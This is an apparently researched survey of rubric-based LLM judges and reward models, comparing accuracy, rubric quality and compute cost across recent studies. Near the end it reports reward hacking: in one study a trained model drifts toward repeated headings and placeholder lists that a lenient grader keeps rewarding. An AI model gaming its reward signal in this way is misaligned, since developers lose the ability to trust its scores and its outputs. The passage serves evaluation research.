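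Xu and colleagues prove that the generator's updates are noisier than the judge's, provided that the generator's gradients are not much smaller than the judge's. The proof counts variation between rubrics for the generator but not for the judge, which biases the comparison. It also doesn't quite match the actual training, where the judge scores rubrics without randomness, so a weak judge makes fixed mistakes instead of random ones. The practical argument still holds, since a more accurate judge gives rewards that reflect the rubrics better.

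The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts. It separates Precise IF, a test of exact instruction-following, because it strongly affects the averages.

| Judge | All ten tests | Precise IF | Mean of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted for rubric and verdict | 58.9 | 21.9 | 63.0 |
| Rubric-RM | 70.1 | 34.4 | 74.1 |
| Rubric-ARM, generator first | 72.4 | 24.4 | 77.6 |
| Rubric-ARM, no format reward | 72.6 | 25.6 | 77.8 |
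| Rubric-ARM | 74.8 | 41.9 | 78.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 78.5 | 57.5 | 80.8 |

Alternating training improved on Rubric-RM by more than 4 points, and the gain holds without Precise IF. The evidence on the order of training is weaker. Starting with the generator lowered the average from 74.8 to 72.4, but about 70% of that drop comes from Precise IF. That test's scores are all multiples of 1/160, so it probably has about 160 items. On the other nine tests, the order changed the average by less than a point, and starting with the generator gave the better score on four. Precise IF also seems sensitive to the set-up, because untrained Qwen3-8B scored 21.9% here and 8.1% in Liu and colleagues' version of the same comparison.

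### A rubric for a thumb war

In one test prompt, the user describes the suffering that wars cause, then asks whether a thumb war is violent and mentions caring about both physical and psychological violence. People preferred an answer that calls a thumb war a harmless pastime over one that discusses armed conflict. JudgeLRM chose the answer about armed conflict. RRM-7B, another judge that reasons before deciding, gave no verdict because its reasoning became muddled.

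Rubric-ARM's generator wrote six criteria from the prompt alone:

| Type | Criterion, in short |
|---|---|
| Hard rule | Directly addresses whether a thumb war is violence |
| Hard rule | Considers both physical and psychological violence |
| Principle | Defines and distinguishes the relevant concepts |
| Principle | Gives a balanced analysis from several perspectives |
| Principle | Supports its conclusions with reasoning or evidence |
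| Principle | Keeps a respectful and empathetic tone |

The judge noted that the answer about armed conflict never mentions thumb wars, failed it on the first hard rule, and chose the other answer. The rubric worked by making the judge check whether each answer addressed the question. But both hard rules restate the user's request, and the four principles would suit almost any question about ethics. An essay question often has no explicit constraints, so nearly all of its rubric would be principles. This may be why Rubric-ARM led RM-R1, which has no separate rubric generator, by only about 3 points on WritingPreferenceBench.

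### Why a generated rubric can make a judge worse

A poor rubric can be worse than none. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o with rubrics from several sources and measured how often it chose the better of two answers. The test used 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench and 10,200 from PPE, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers.

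| Rubric given to GPT-4o | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Split and filtered, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Split and filtered, weights corrected for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 |

Shen and colleagues identify several faults in generated rubrics. Some criteria are so broad that nearly every answer meets them, and some favour the worse answer. Others overlap, so a single quality counts several times. A rubric may also omit the quality on which the two answers being compared actually differ.

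Their fix starts with eight sample answers to the prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. If more than two answers meet a criterion, a model splits it into narrower ones. One filter then removes any criterion that ranks answers from the small Llama 3 8B above GPT-4o's, and another removes near-duplicates. The cycle stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the process expanded the average rubric from about 7 criteria to about 20.

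A simplified version of their mathematics shows why overlap matters. Suppose there are $m$ equally weighted criteria. Each leans towards the right verdict by $\mu$, has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and has a correlation of $\rho$ with every other criterion's noise. Then

$$P(\text{wrong verdict}) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}\right)$$

The last fraction acts as the effective number of independent criteria. If $\rho$ is 0.5, going from 7 criteria to 20 raises it only from 1.75 to 1.90. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the same increase raises it from 4.4 to 6.9. The final step therefore sets the weights to $w \propto \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's verdicts. This reduces the influence of criteria that duplicate one another, and it requires no preference labels.

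The JudgeBench gain may not carry over to writing. JudgeBench questions cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, so a rubric based on sample answers could include the solution. The best version scored 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone and 72.4% with samples from Gemini alone. PPE is closer to open-ended writing, and ordinary rubrics lowered accuracy on it even when the model had seen sample answers. After splitting, filtering and reweighting, the rubrics raised accuracy by 6.6 points over using no rubric. This is stronger evidence for the method than the JudgeBench gain.

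The filter's assumption that a stronger model writes better answers is also risky. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail where people prefer caution or brevity, and recommend switching the filter off then. It could well fail for literary taste too.

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained a judge to reject bad rubrics. In a preliminary test on 300 difficult pairs, a judge built on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 rated highly, and 49.3% with rubrics that GPT-5 rated poorly. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so some of this difference comes from how the researchers selected the rubrics. The results still show that the judge's verdict depends on the rubric's content.

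To create training data, the researchers had the untrained model write 16 rubrics for each pair and measured how far each rubric moved the model's verdict towards or away from the preferred answer. The generator then learned to write rubrics like the most helpful one. The judge learned to label a rubric "helpful" or "misleading" before using it. If it labels a rubric misleading, the system judges the pair again without one.

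Kawabata and Sugawara compare this system with a judge trained to reason about the same preferences without rubrics, which the Rubric-ARM study did not do. Across four benchmarks, the judge without rubrics averaged 74.7%. Adding rubrics from the untrained generator raised the average to 75.6%, and the full system reached 78.5%. Generated rubrics can therefore help beyond the effect of training on more preferences, but the 3.8-point gain is much smaller than the 16 points between Rubric-ARM and its untrained baseline. Unlike Rubric-ARM's generator, Kawabata and Sugawara's is given both answers before it writes the rubric.

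### Do the rubrics work for other judges?

A generator trained with one judge may learn to write criteria that only that judge understands. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EVOLM*, tested this by pairing a trained generator with unfamiliar judges. The generator is Qwen3-8B, and its training judge is the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose weights never change. For a question $q$, a rubric $r$ and a better and worse answer $a^+$ and $a^-$, the generator's reward is

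$$R = 0.7\,\big[J(q,r,a^+) - J(q,r,a^-)\big] + 0.3\,F(r)$$

where $J$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1, and $F$ is 1 if the rubric has a valid format and 0 otherwise. A rubric thus earns more the further apart it moves the two scores. The training uses no human preferences. Li and colleagues assume, for example, that answers from a later stage of a model's training are better than its earlier ones.

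The next table compares rubrics the generator wrote before and after training. The figures are average accuracies on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and on JudgeBench.

| Judge using the rubrics | RewardBench 2, before | After | JudgeBench, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (training judge) | 26.2 | 46.0 | 36.6 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7 | 62.4 | 49.3 | 63.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 40.5 | 43.9 | 37.9 | 40.2 |
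| Mistral-7B | 30.1 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 35.8 |

The trained rubrics helped Qwen3-8B even more than they helped the judge used in training. Results outside the Qwen family were mixed. On RewardBench 2, Mistral-7B did worse overall with the trained rubrics, including drops from 38.5% to 31.9% on safety and from 34.2% to 22.1% in a category called Ties. OLMo-3-7B did worse on maths, safety and staying on topic. Its average rose because it gained 25 points in Ties, and would have fallen slightly with Ties excluded. On JudgeBench's maths questions, OLMo-3-7B's accuracy dropped from 37.5% to 26.8%.

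Li and colleagues also trained three generators with five small judges at once. They report that all three beat the single-judge version with every judge tested, but their own figures contradict this. With OLMo-3-7B as the judge, two of the three scored lower than the single-judge generator on both benchmarks, and lower than the untrained generator on RewardBench 2. Only the generator whose reward used the judges' votes and agreement, and ignored the size of the score gap, improved OLMo's results.

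The trained rubrics help a small judge partly by including facts it would otherwise have to work out. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained generator listed steps to check, such as whether the answer uses the area formula correctly. The trained generator gave 80% of the weight to a criterion that names the answer, 144. The judge only has to look for that number, but it would penalise correct answers if the generator had got the number wrong. For a constrained writing task, the trained rubric named the required keyword and the forbidden words, while the untrained one had only the heading "Keyword Frequency". An essay without such constraints offers fewer facts to put in a rubric, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on purely subjective criteria is less clear.

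### Are generated criteria too shallow?

Şahinuç and colleagues argue that generated criteria tend to be shallow in expert fields. If they are right, a generator could write sensible criteria for a chat question but still miss what matters in a review of a scientific paper.

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares judges' own rubrics with human ones most directly. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers covering chat, instructions, science, code and safety. Two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Each judge then compared the answers with no rubric, with its own rubric and with the human rubric.

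| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |

All seven judges in the full comparison did 22 to 28 points better with human rubrics than with generated ones. Sampling more generated rubrics or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap. Generated rubrics covered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and more than half of the generated criteria matched none of the human ones.

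In one example, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. The human rubric, written by annotators, requires the answer to notice the missing information and ask for it. The generated rubric omits this requirement and checks the arithmetic, so it favours an answer that invents a rate of 3% over one that asks the user.

The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs, because Zhang and colleagues kept cases in which the worse answer looks more impressive or the judges' reasoning tends to fail. This selection is why some judges score below 50% without a rubric. They also checked some of the human rubrics against other models' answers to make sure the criteria could separate good answers from bad. The rubric comparison covers only prompted generators, so it doesn't show how much training like Rubric-ARM's would help.

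RubricBench also doesn't test expert fields, but a generator that misses half of the important criteria in everyday requests is unlikely to do better on scientific papers. Two studies used HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Li and colleagues ranked pairs of answers by the doctors' rubrics and then by generated ones. The two rankings agreed on 58.4% of pairs when their trained generator wrote the rubrics and on 52.5% when GPT-4.1 did, while guessing would give about 50%. Training helped, but these results still support the objection.

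Liu and colleagues trained a version of Rubric-RM on rubrics from science and medicine. It scored 68.3% on HealthBench, compared with 51.8% for untrained Qwen3-8B writing its own rubrics. Training on rubrics from the field helped, but a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 scored 66.9% without a separate rubric generator. Neither study tests peer reviews or student essays.

### Predicting a preference is different from obeying a rubric

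Most of these systems aim to predict which answer people prefer, so a rubric counts as good if it leads the judge to that answer. A university with its own marking criteria needs a judge that applies those criteria even when they conflict with common taste.

Rubric-ARM's training doesn't require the judge's verdict to follow from the rubric. The accuracy reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the preference label. The format reward makes the judge discuss each criterion, but it can do that and still choose the answer it would have chosen without the rubric. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report giving their judge a rubric that favours the rejected answer, which would show whether the verdict follows the rubric.

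The judge in *C2* could be unsuitable when the rubric is an instruction to follow. In its training data, a rubric is "misleading" if it moves the verdict away from the answer people preferred. Suppose a teacher wants plain prose and penalises vivid imagery, while most readers enjoy imagery. The judge may label the teacher's rubric misleading and ignore it. This behaviour is useful when a system has to cope with bad rubrics it wrote itself.

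RubricBench offers some evidence that strong prompted judges follow a rubric they didn't write. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer in only 39% of pairs by itself and in 85% with the human criteria, so the rubric must have changed many of its verdicts. None of the judges did much better than 85%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors partly to ambiguous preferences and partly to judges treating requirements as optional. In one case the rubric required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it, then chose that answer because it explained the problem better. The comparison of rubric sources includes no small judge trained for grading, so it doesn't show whether Rubric-RM or SciRM would follow human criteria as well.

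The results favour writing at least part of the rubric for a new task by hand. When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash two criteria drawn at random from each human rubric, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 58% when it used a full rubric it had written itself. Among the generated rubrics, those from CheckEval, a method in which a model expands general criteria chosen by people, covered the most human criteria.

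## How cheap can a judge be before its scores suffer?

The costs of a trained judge are labeling texts, training the judge, running it on every text, and repeating some of this work when the rubric changes. Saving on one can increase another. For example, a judge with the criteria built into its weights can be very fast, but it has to be retrained for each new rubric.

### Three days on one GPU

Şahinuç and colleagues trained SciRM in about three days (72 GPU-hours) on one 80-gigabyte A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. They don't say whether the three days cover both training stages. Thunder Compute (2026), which rents out GPUs, listed the chip in November 2026 at $1.09 an hour on its own service, $3.43 on AWS and $5.03 on Google Cloud. At those prices, the training would cost $78, $247 or $362, or twice as much if each stage took three days.

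Training your own judge pays off once it has saved that much in fees for a commercial one. If training costs $T$, the commercial judge charges $f$ per judgment and your own judge costs $c$ per judgment to run, the number of judgments needed is

$$N = \frac{T}{f - c}$$

The fee depends on the length of the input and output. SciRM's printed verdict on a review comment is about 200 tokens long. Suppose the rubric, the graded examples and the comment total 1,000 tokens. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) lists GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, so one judgment costs $0.0055. To estimate $c$, suppose SciRM takes a third of a second per judgment, about as long as Rubric-ARM takes in the timings below, and the GPU is never idle. The table shows how many judgments it then takes to recover the cost of training.

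| Commercial judge | Fee per judgment | A100 at $1.09 an hour | At $3.43 | At $5.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $0.0055 | 14,500 | 48,000 | 72,000 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.0017 | 51,000 | 186,000 | 306,000 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.0005 | 225,000 | 1.9 million | never |

SciRM scores a review comment on up to five aspects, so 14,500 judgments cover about 2,900 comments. A large conference would soon pass that number, but a single department might not. The figures exclude staff time, labels and failed training runs. They hold only if the commercial judge does no hidden reasoning, which providers charge for, and its scores are as useful as SciRM's. If the GPU sits idle 90% of the time, each SciRM judgment costs ten times as much, and the figure for GPT-5.4 mini at the cheapest rental price rises from 51,000 to 123,000.

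The choice of commercial judge can affect when training pays for itself more than the rental price does. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) reports the actual costs of several models in May 2026. With reasoning switched on, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost 16 cents per proof and the open model GPT-OSS-120B cost 0.16 cents. SciRM's training would pay for itself after about 500 gradings at Opus 4.7's price and about 52,000 at GPT-OSS-120B's. Proofs are longer than review comments, so the exact figures would differ for review comments. But a university that wants to save money should compare a trained judge with a cheap hosted model as well as with the most expensive one.

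### Labels can cost more than the GPU

Anyone satisfied with SciRM's existing training can download the model and avoid the cost of training. For a new judge, labels may cost more than GPU time. RevUtil contains 40,000 labels from GPT-4o. At the $0.0055 per label assumed above, a similar set would cost $220, nearly three times the cheapest GPU bill. The actual cost would probably be higher, because RevUtil's labelling prompts were longer than that price assumes.

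Human labels cost far more. RevUtil's three annotators each scored about 1,430 comments on four aspects, or roughly 17,000 judgments in total. If each judgment took a minute and the annotators earned $20 an hour, the labels would cost about $5,700. R3's filtered set of 4,000 examples suggests that careful selection can reduce the number of training labels. Testing the judge still requires some human labels, and a new rubric needs a new test set even if the judge needs no retraining.

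### What long reasoning costs

Xu and colleagues list how long several judges take to compare the answers to 100 prompts from RewardBench 2. The table adds the cost of judging 1,000 prompts on an A100 rented at $1.09 an hour, and each judge's average accuracy on the ten tests in the Rubric-ARM study.

| Judge | Seconds per 100 prompts | Rental per 1,000 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | 25.7 | $0.08 | 53.8% |
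| Rubric-ARM (two 8B models) | 33.5 | $0.10 | 74.8% |
| Rubric-RM (two 8B models) | 105.1 | $0.32 | 70.1% |
| RM-R1-7B, from a DeepSeek-distilled model | 170.8 | $0.52 | 59.4% |
| RRM-7B | 203.4 | $0.62 | 57.8% |
| RM-R1-7B, from Qwen2.5 | 260.4 | $0.79 | 61.7% |

The Qwen2.5 version of RM-R1 takes nearly eight times as long as Rubric-ARM because it writes much longer reasoning. Xu and colleagues copied the times for JudgeLRM, RRM and RM-R1 from the earlier OpenRubrics paper, so hardware differences may explain some of the gap. The safest comparison is between Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM, which use models of the same size. Rubric-RM is less accurate than Rubric-ARM. It also takes three times as long, mainly because its rubrics are longer.

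The slower judges in this table are not more accurate, but the judges also differ in their starting models and training data, so the table doesn't show that reasoning is useless. Even the slowest judge costs less than a tenth of a cent per comparison, which hardly matters to a teacher with 200 essays but matters more to a developer who needs millions of scores.

At the GPT-5.4 prices above, cutting a judge's output from SciRM's 200-token verdicts to ten tokens lowers the fee from $0.0055 to $0.0027, or by about half. Nearly all of the rest pays for reading the rubric, the examples and the text, so a much cheaper judge would also have to read less. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) calculate in *SLMJURY* that a ten-token verdict can be almost 800 times cheaper than a reasoned one, but they assume that the reasoning fills its whole allowance of 8,192 tokens and that reading the input costs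 next to nothing.

### Reading scores from inside the model

Each layer of a language model turns every token of a text into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculates scores directly from these numbers, using simple formulas called linear probes.

The team used LoRA to train Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters as ordinary scalar reward models on 95,017 preference pairs, then froze them. Next, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash scored 20,000 responses from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. The average of the two models' scores served as the label.

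To score a new response, the frozen model reads the prompt and the response once. From each of six layers, the program takes the hidden state at the end of the response and the average hidden state over the whole response. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this gives 49,152 numbers. After rescaling, they form a list $z$, and the score for quality $k$ is

$$s_k = 1 + \frac{4}{1+e^{-(w_k \cdot z + b_k)}}$$

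where training sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ to match the labels. If the weighted sum $w_k \cdot z + b_k$ is 0, the score is 3, and if it is 1.1, the score is 4. The overall score is the average of the five. The probes have only about 246,000 weights between them, so nearly all the computing time goes into reading the text.

The next table gives accuracy on three standard benchmarks and on 1,000 response pairs from educational apps for Chinese and English. Teachers chose the better response in each of these pairs. AutoRubric has the untrained Qwen3-8B write out its judgement using a fixed rubric. Times are the totals for all four tests on two older V100 GPUs.

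| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Teachers' choices | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeRM (4B) | 68.2% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 61.5% | 23 minutes |
| ProbeRM (8B) | 69.5% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 64.4% | 33 minutes |
| Skywork scalar model (8B) | 71.5% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 56.5% | 27–30 minutes |
| AutoRubric (8B) | 57.8% | 52.7% | 62.1% | 50.5% | 11.5 hours |

ProbeRM is about 20 times faster than AutoRubric and more accurate on all four tests. Some of the speed comes from scoring each response separately. RM-Bench has six responses per prompt, which are compared in nine pairs. ProbeRM processes six texts and compares their scores, while a judge that takes one pair at a time processes 18 texts. Scalar reward models also score each response separately and run about as fast as ProbeRM.

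ProbeRM's lead over prompted judges on the teachers' choices may come partly from how Wang and colleagues count errors. They count ties and unreadable verdicts as wrong. ProbeRM's scores almost never tie because they have many decimal places. The untrained Qwen3-4B, by contrast, must often have failed to name a winner, since it scored only 16.1% where guessing would give 50%.

In one ablation, the team fitted the probes to the original Qwen3-8B, without any LoRA training. Average accuracy over the four tests was 66.0%, compared with 68.1% for the full method and 62.5% for the scalar reward model without probes. Someone with labelled texts and a small budget could therefore run an ordinary open model over them once, save the hidden states and fit the probes, and lose about two points of accuracy.

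The five scores partly overlap. When the team made 200 good responses worse in one respect at a time, the matching score always fell the most, but other scores could fall almost as much. Making a response less clear lowered its clarity score by 0.93 and its compliance score by 0.86. Introducing factual errors lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, a drop that a user would hardly notice.

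ProbeRM has to be retrained for each new rubric because its input never includes the rubric. New criteria need new labels and new probes, but the language model can stay the same. Repeating the original labelling would take 40,000 gradings and cost about $220, assuming the GPT-5.4 price used earlier and that each call returns all five scores. ProbeRM also reads at most 4,096 tokens and drops the middle of anything longer, which is a serious limitation for long stories.

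### Matching a text to a score description

Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026), in *RubriX*, keep the rubric in the input but don't generate any text. A version of Qwen3-8B trained with LoRA reads the criterion and the text to be graded, and two small networks help turn what it reads into lists of 512 numbers. One list represents the text together with the criterion. Each score description gets a list of its own. If $c_k$ is the cosine similarity between the text's list and the list for level $k$ (1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated), then the probability of that level is

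$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,c_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{100\,c_j}}$$

Suppose a three-level rubric gives similarities of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.49. The probabilities are 11%, 84% and 4%, so RubriX chooses the middle level.

The training loss has two parts. One rewards a high probability for the correct level. The other, the ranked probability score, penalises distant mistakes more than near ones:

$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\left(P_k - \mathbf{1}[y \le k]\right)^2$$

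Here $K$ is the number of levels, $y$ is the correct one, and $P_k$ is the predicted probability that the level is $k$ or lower. If the correct score is 1 out of 5, a confident prediction of 2 gets a penalty of 0.25, and a confident prediction of 5 gets a penalty of 1. SciRM's reward is the same for both mistakes.

Training used 34,261 examples and took 2.8 hours on one H100, the A100's successor. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. At that rate, the training run would cost about $7, though a short rental would probably cost more.

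RubriX accepts a new rubric without retraining, but how well it applies one depends on where the rubric comes from. On 6,749 judgments with rubrics left out of training, it chose the exact level 75.4% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 57.1% for Jev, a commercial model that also scores options without generating text. Three-quarters of those judgments come from the Feedback Collection, where a judge can do well without reading the rubric. The tests with human ratings are more informative. The figures below are average Spearman correlations with those ratings.

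| Test | What people rated | RubriX | Qwen3-8B, untrained | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIPSE | Essays by learners of English | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| SummEval | News summaries | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| HealthBench | Health conversations | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| BiGGen | Varied tasks, each with its own rubric | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

On essays, training improved the ranking only slightly, and the untrained model was better at choosing the exact score. On BiGGen, the test with the most varied rubrics, RubriX did clearly worse than the model it was built from. Paramasivam and Rajkumar say this is probably because RubriX processes the text and the score description separately, so it can't check the text for a specific fact that the description mentions. They recommend RubriX mainly to people who can fine-tune it on rubrics like their own.

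Separate reading also makes RubriX fast, because it can process each score description once and reuse the saved result for every later text. A judgment then takes about 28 milliseconds however long the rubric is, which works out to roughly 55,000 judgments per dollar at the March price if the GPU stays busy. Paramasivam and Rajkumar report that RubriX is 18.8 times faster than the untrained Qwen3-8B on a five-level rubric with 3,000 tokens, or more than 2,000 words, per level. But with ten tokens per level, Qwen3-8B takes only 32 milliseconds, because they have it answer with a single letter. The actionability rubric describes each score in a sentence or two, so for a rubric like that, RubriX would save little time over a prompted model that gives no reasons.

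### Do small models need training at all?

Laddha and colleagues tested 16 general models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, none of them trained as judges. In a yes/no test, each judge used a reference solution to decide whether another model's solution to a question was correct. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, was right 89.6% of the time using at most ten tokens. Phi-4-mini, about a quarter of the size, reached 88.2%.

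The judges also rated texts from 1 to 5. The reference scores came from people on SummEval and from two much larger language models on MT-Bench's 80 conversations. These are the Spearman correlations for the five best yes/no judges.

| Judge | Yes/no rank | SummEval (people's scores) | MT-Bench (larger models' scores) | MT-Bench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 2 |
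| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 5 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1 |

Phi-4 ranks first at yes/no judging but ninth at scoring conversations, when scoring is measured by agreement with larger models. When people supplied the scores, Phi-4 came first again, ahead of both of its reasoning versions. Across all 16 judges, yes/no accuracy also had a 0.84 correlation with agreement with people on SummEval. Laddha and colleagues conclude that yes/no judging and scoring need different abilities, and they recommend reasoning models for open-ended scoring. However, their study gives little reason to use reasoning models when the aim is to match human readers, at least on short summaries.

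Grayzel concludes from a study of 200 maths proofs that a cheap judge is good enough for pass/fail decisions but an expensive one is safer for graded scores. The cheap GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human pass/fail decisions 87.5% of the time and the expensive Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time, a difference well within sampling error. When the judges ranked the proofs, Opus had a correlation of 0.72 with the human scores, compared with 0.62 to 0.68 for the three cheap judges.

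Both studies gave the yes/no judges a reference solution, which makes judging much easier but isn't available for essays and stories. On the peer-review rubrics, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored no better on the five-point scales than a program that ignores the comment. A small untrained model may be enough for a narrow question with a clear answer, such as whether an essay cites two sources, but it needs testing against human labels before it is used for graded judgements of quality.

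Small models also differ in how much an instruction changes their judgments. When Laddha and colleagues told the judges to be lenient and give partial credit, Llama 3.1 8B's yes/no accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, while Qwen3-14B's barely changed. Resistance to such an instruction is a strength when an answer is simply right or wrong, but it could be a fault in a judge that is supposed to follow a teacher's rubric. The test can't distinguish useful resistance from a failure to follow instructions.

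### One sentence of criteria and eight scores

Lail and Markham tried to improve prompted judges without training them. They used 1,753 items from RewardBench 2, each with one right response and three wrong ones. The judge scored every response from 1 to 10 and had to give the right one the highest score. In one technique, they added a sentence of criteria suited to the type of question, such as whether the response answers the user's query and stays on topic. In another, they collected eight scores per response and averaged them.

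| Judge and method | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, one score, with criteria | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores, with criteria | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores, with criteria | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores, with criteria | 85.8% | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano, eight scores | 71.4% | 0.4 |

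With both techniques, Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger GPT-5.4 at a quarter of the cost. Averaging helped the weakest models most. GPT-5.4 nano gained 19 points and GPT-5.4 gained 10. Averaging three scores gave about 70% of the benefit of averaging eight. Showing the judge a response it had already scored helped slightly with single scores but not with averages. Sending uncertain cases to a larger model was less efficient than averaging a small model's scores.

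Much of the gain from averaging may come from breaking ties. Lail and Markham count a tie as an error, and GPT-5.4 tied on 20.4% of items with one score but only 4.5% when eight were averaged. If every tie were between the right response and one wrong one, and a coin toss settled it, the accuracies would be about 82% and 84%, and the gain would shrink from 10 points to 2. Rubric-ARM, which has to choose a winner each time, gained only 1.4 points from a majority vote of five.

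Ties are normal and harmless when a teacher grades essays on a five-point rubric, so averaging may help less there than it does in the table. Adding the sentence of criteria costs almost nothing, but most of the benefit came from maths and safety questions. The study also tested only commercial models and short chatbot answers.

Averaging repeated scores is still easy to try with a small open judge, and it may help because SciRM's score for the same comment can change from one attempt to the next. But averaging reduces only the errors that vary between attempts, so any harshness a judge learned from GPT-4o would remain.

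## Is an accurate judge also a good training signal for a writing model?

A judge's accuracy is measured on a fixed set of texts, but when the judge is used to train a writing model, the texts change in response to its scores. Suppose a judge gives top marks to one odd kind of text that it should fail, and one in a thousand test items is of this kind. The fault lowers the judge's accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which is too little to notice. But a model that happens to write such a text during training gets a high reward and becomes more likely to write another, and by the end of training it may write little else. Researchers call this reward hacking. SciRM's developers ran into a version of it while training the judge itself, and added a length penalty partly in response.

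In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose for about 240 steps. Claude's score then slipped from 31% to about 28%, while GPT-4o mini's kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. Leniency could explain why GPT-4o mini's scores were higher, but not why the two scores moved in opposite directions. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists.

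The most direct way to test a judge as a training signal is to train a model with it and ask people whether the model improved. LMArena did this for its *preference proxy evaluations*, tuning one model with several reward models and collecting people's votes on the results. This method is expensive, so most of the studies below use a stronger language model in place of people.

### Do better judgments train better models?

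Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how a judge gives its verdicts and how developers use them in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of those criteria that the judge considered met. The judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the more capable GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained models on four test sets.

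The standard judge takes one criterion at a time, writes a critique and answers true or false. The researchers changed one part of this procedure in each test. The table gives each change's average effect on the trained models' test scores, in points out of 100, calculated from the published results.

| Change to the judge | Trained by Qwen2.5-3B | Trained by GPT-OSS-20B | Comparisons improved |
|---|---|---|---|
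| Rating from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | +0.4 | +1.1 | 10 of 16 |
| Verdict first, then critique | +1.8 | about 0 | 12 of 16 |
| Verdict without a critique | +0.8 | −0.2 | 8 of 16 |
| All criteria in one call | −1.2 | −0.4 | 6 of 16 |

The clearest mismatch between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness for training came with ratings. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, training on ratings produced better models in seven of eight comparisons, even though the judge's measured accuracy fell in all four settings where the researchers checked it. They conclude that better judgments don't necessarily produce better models.

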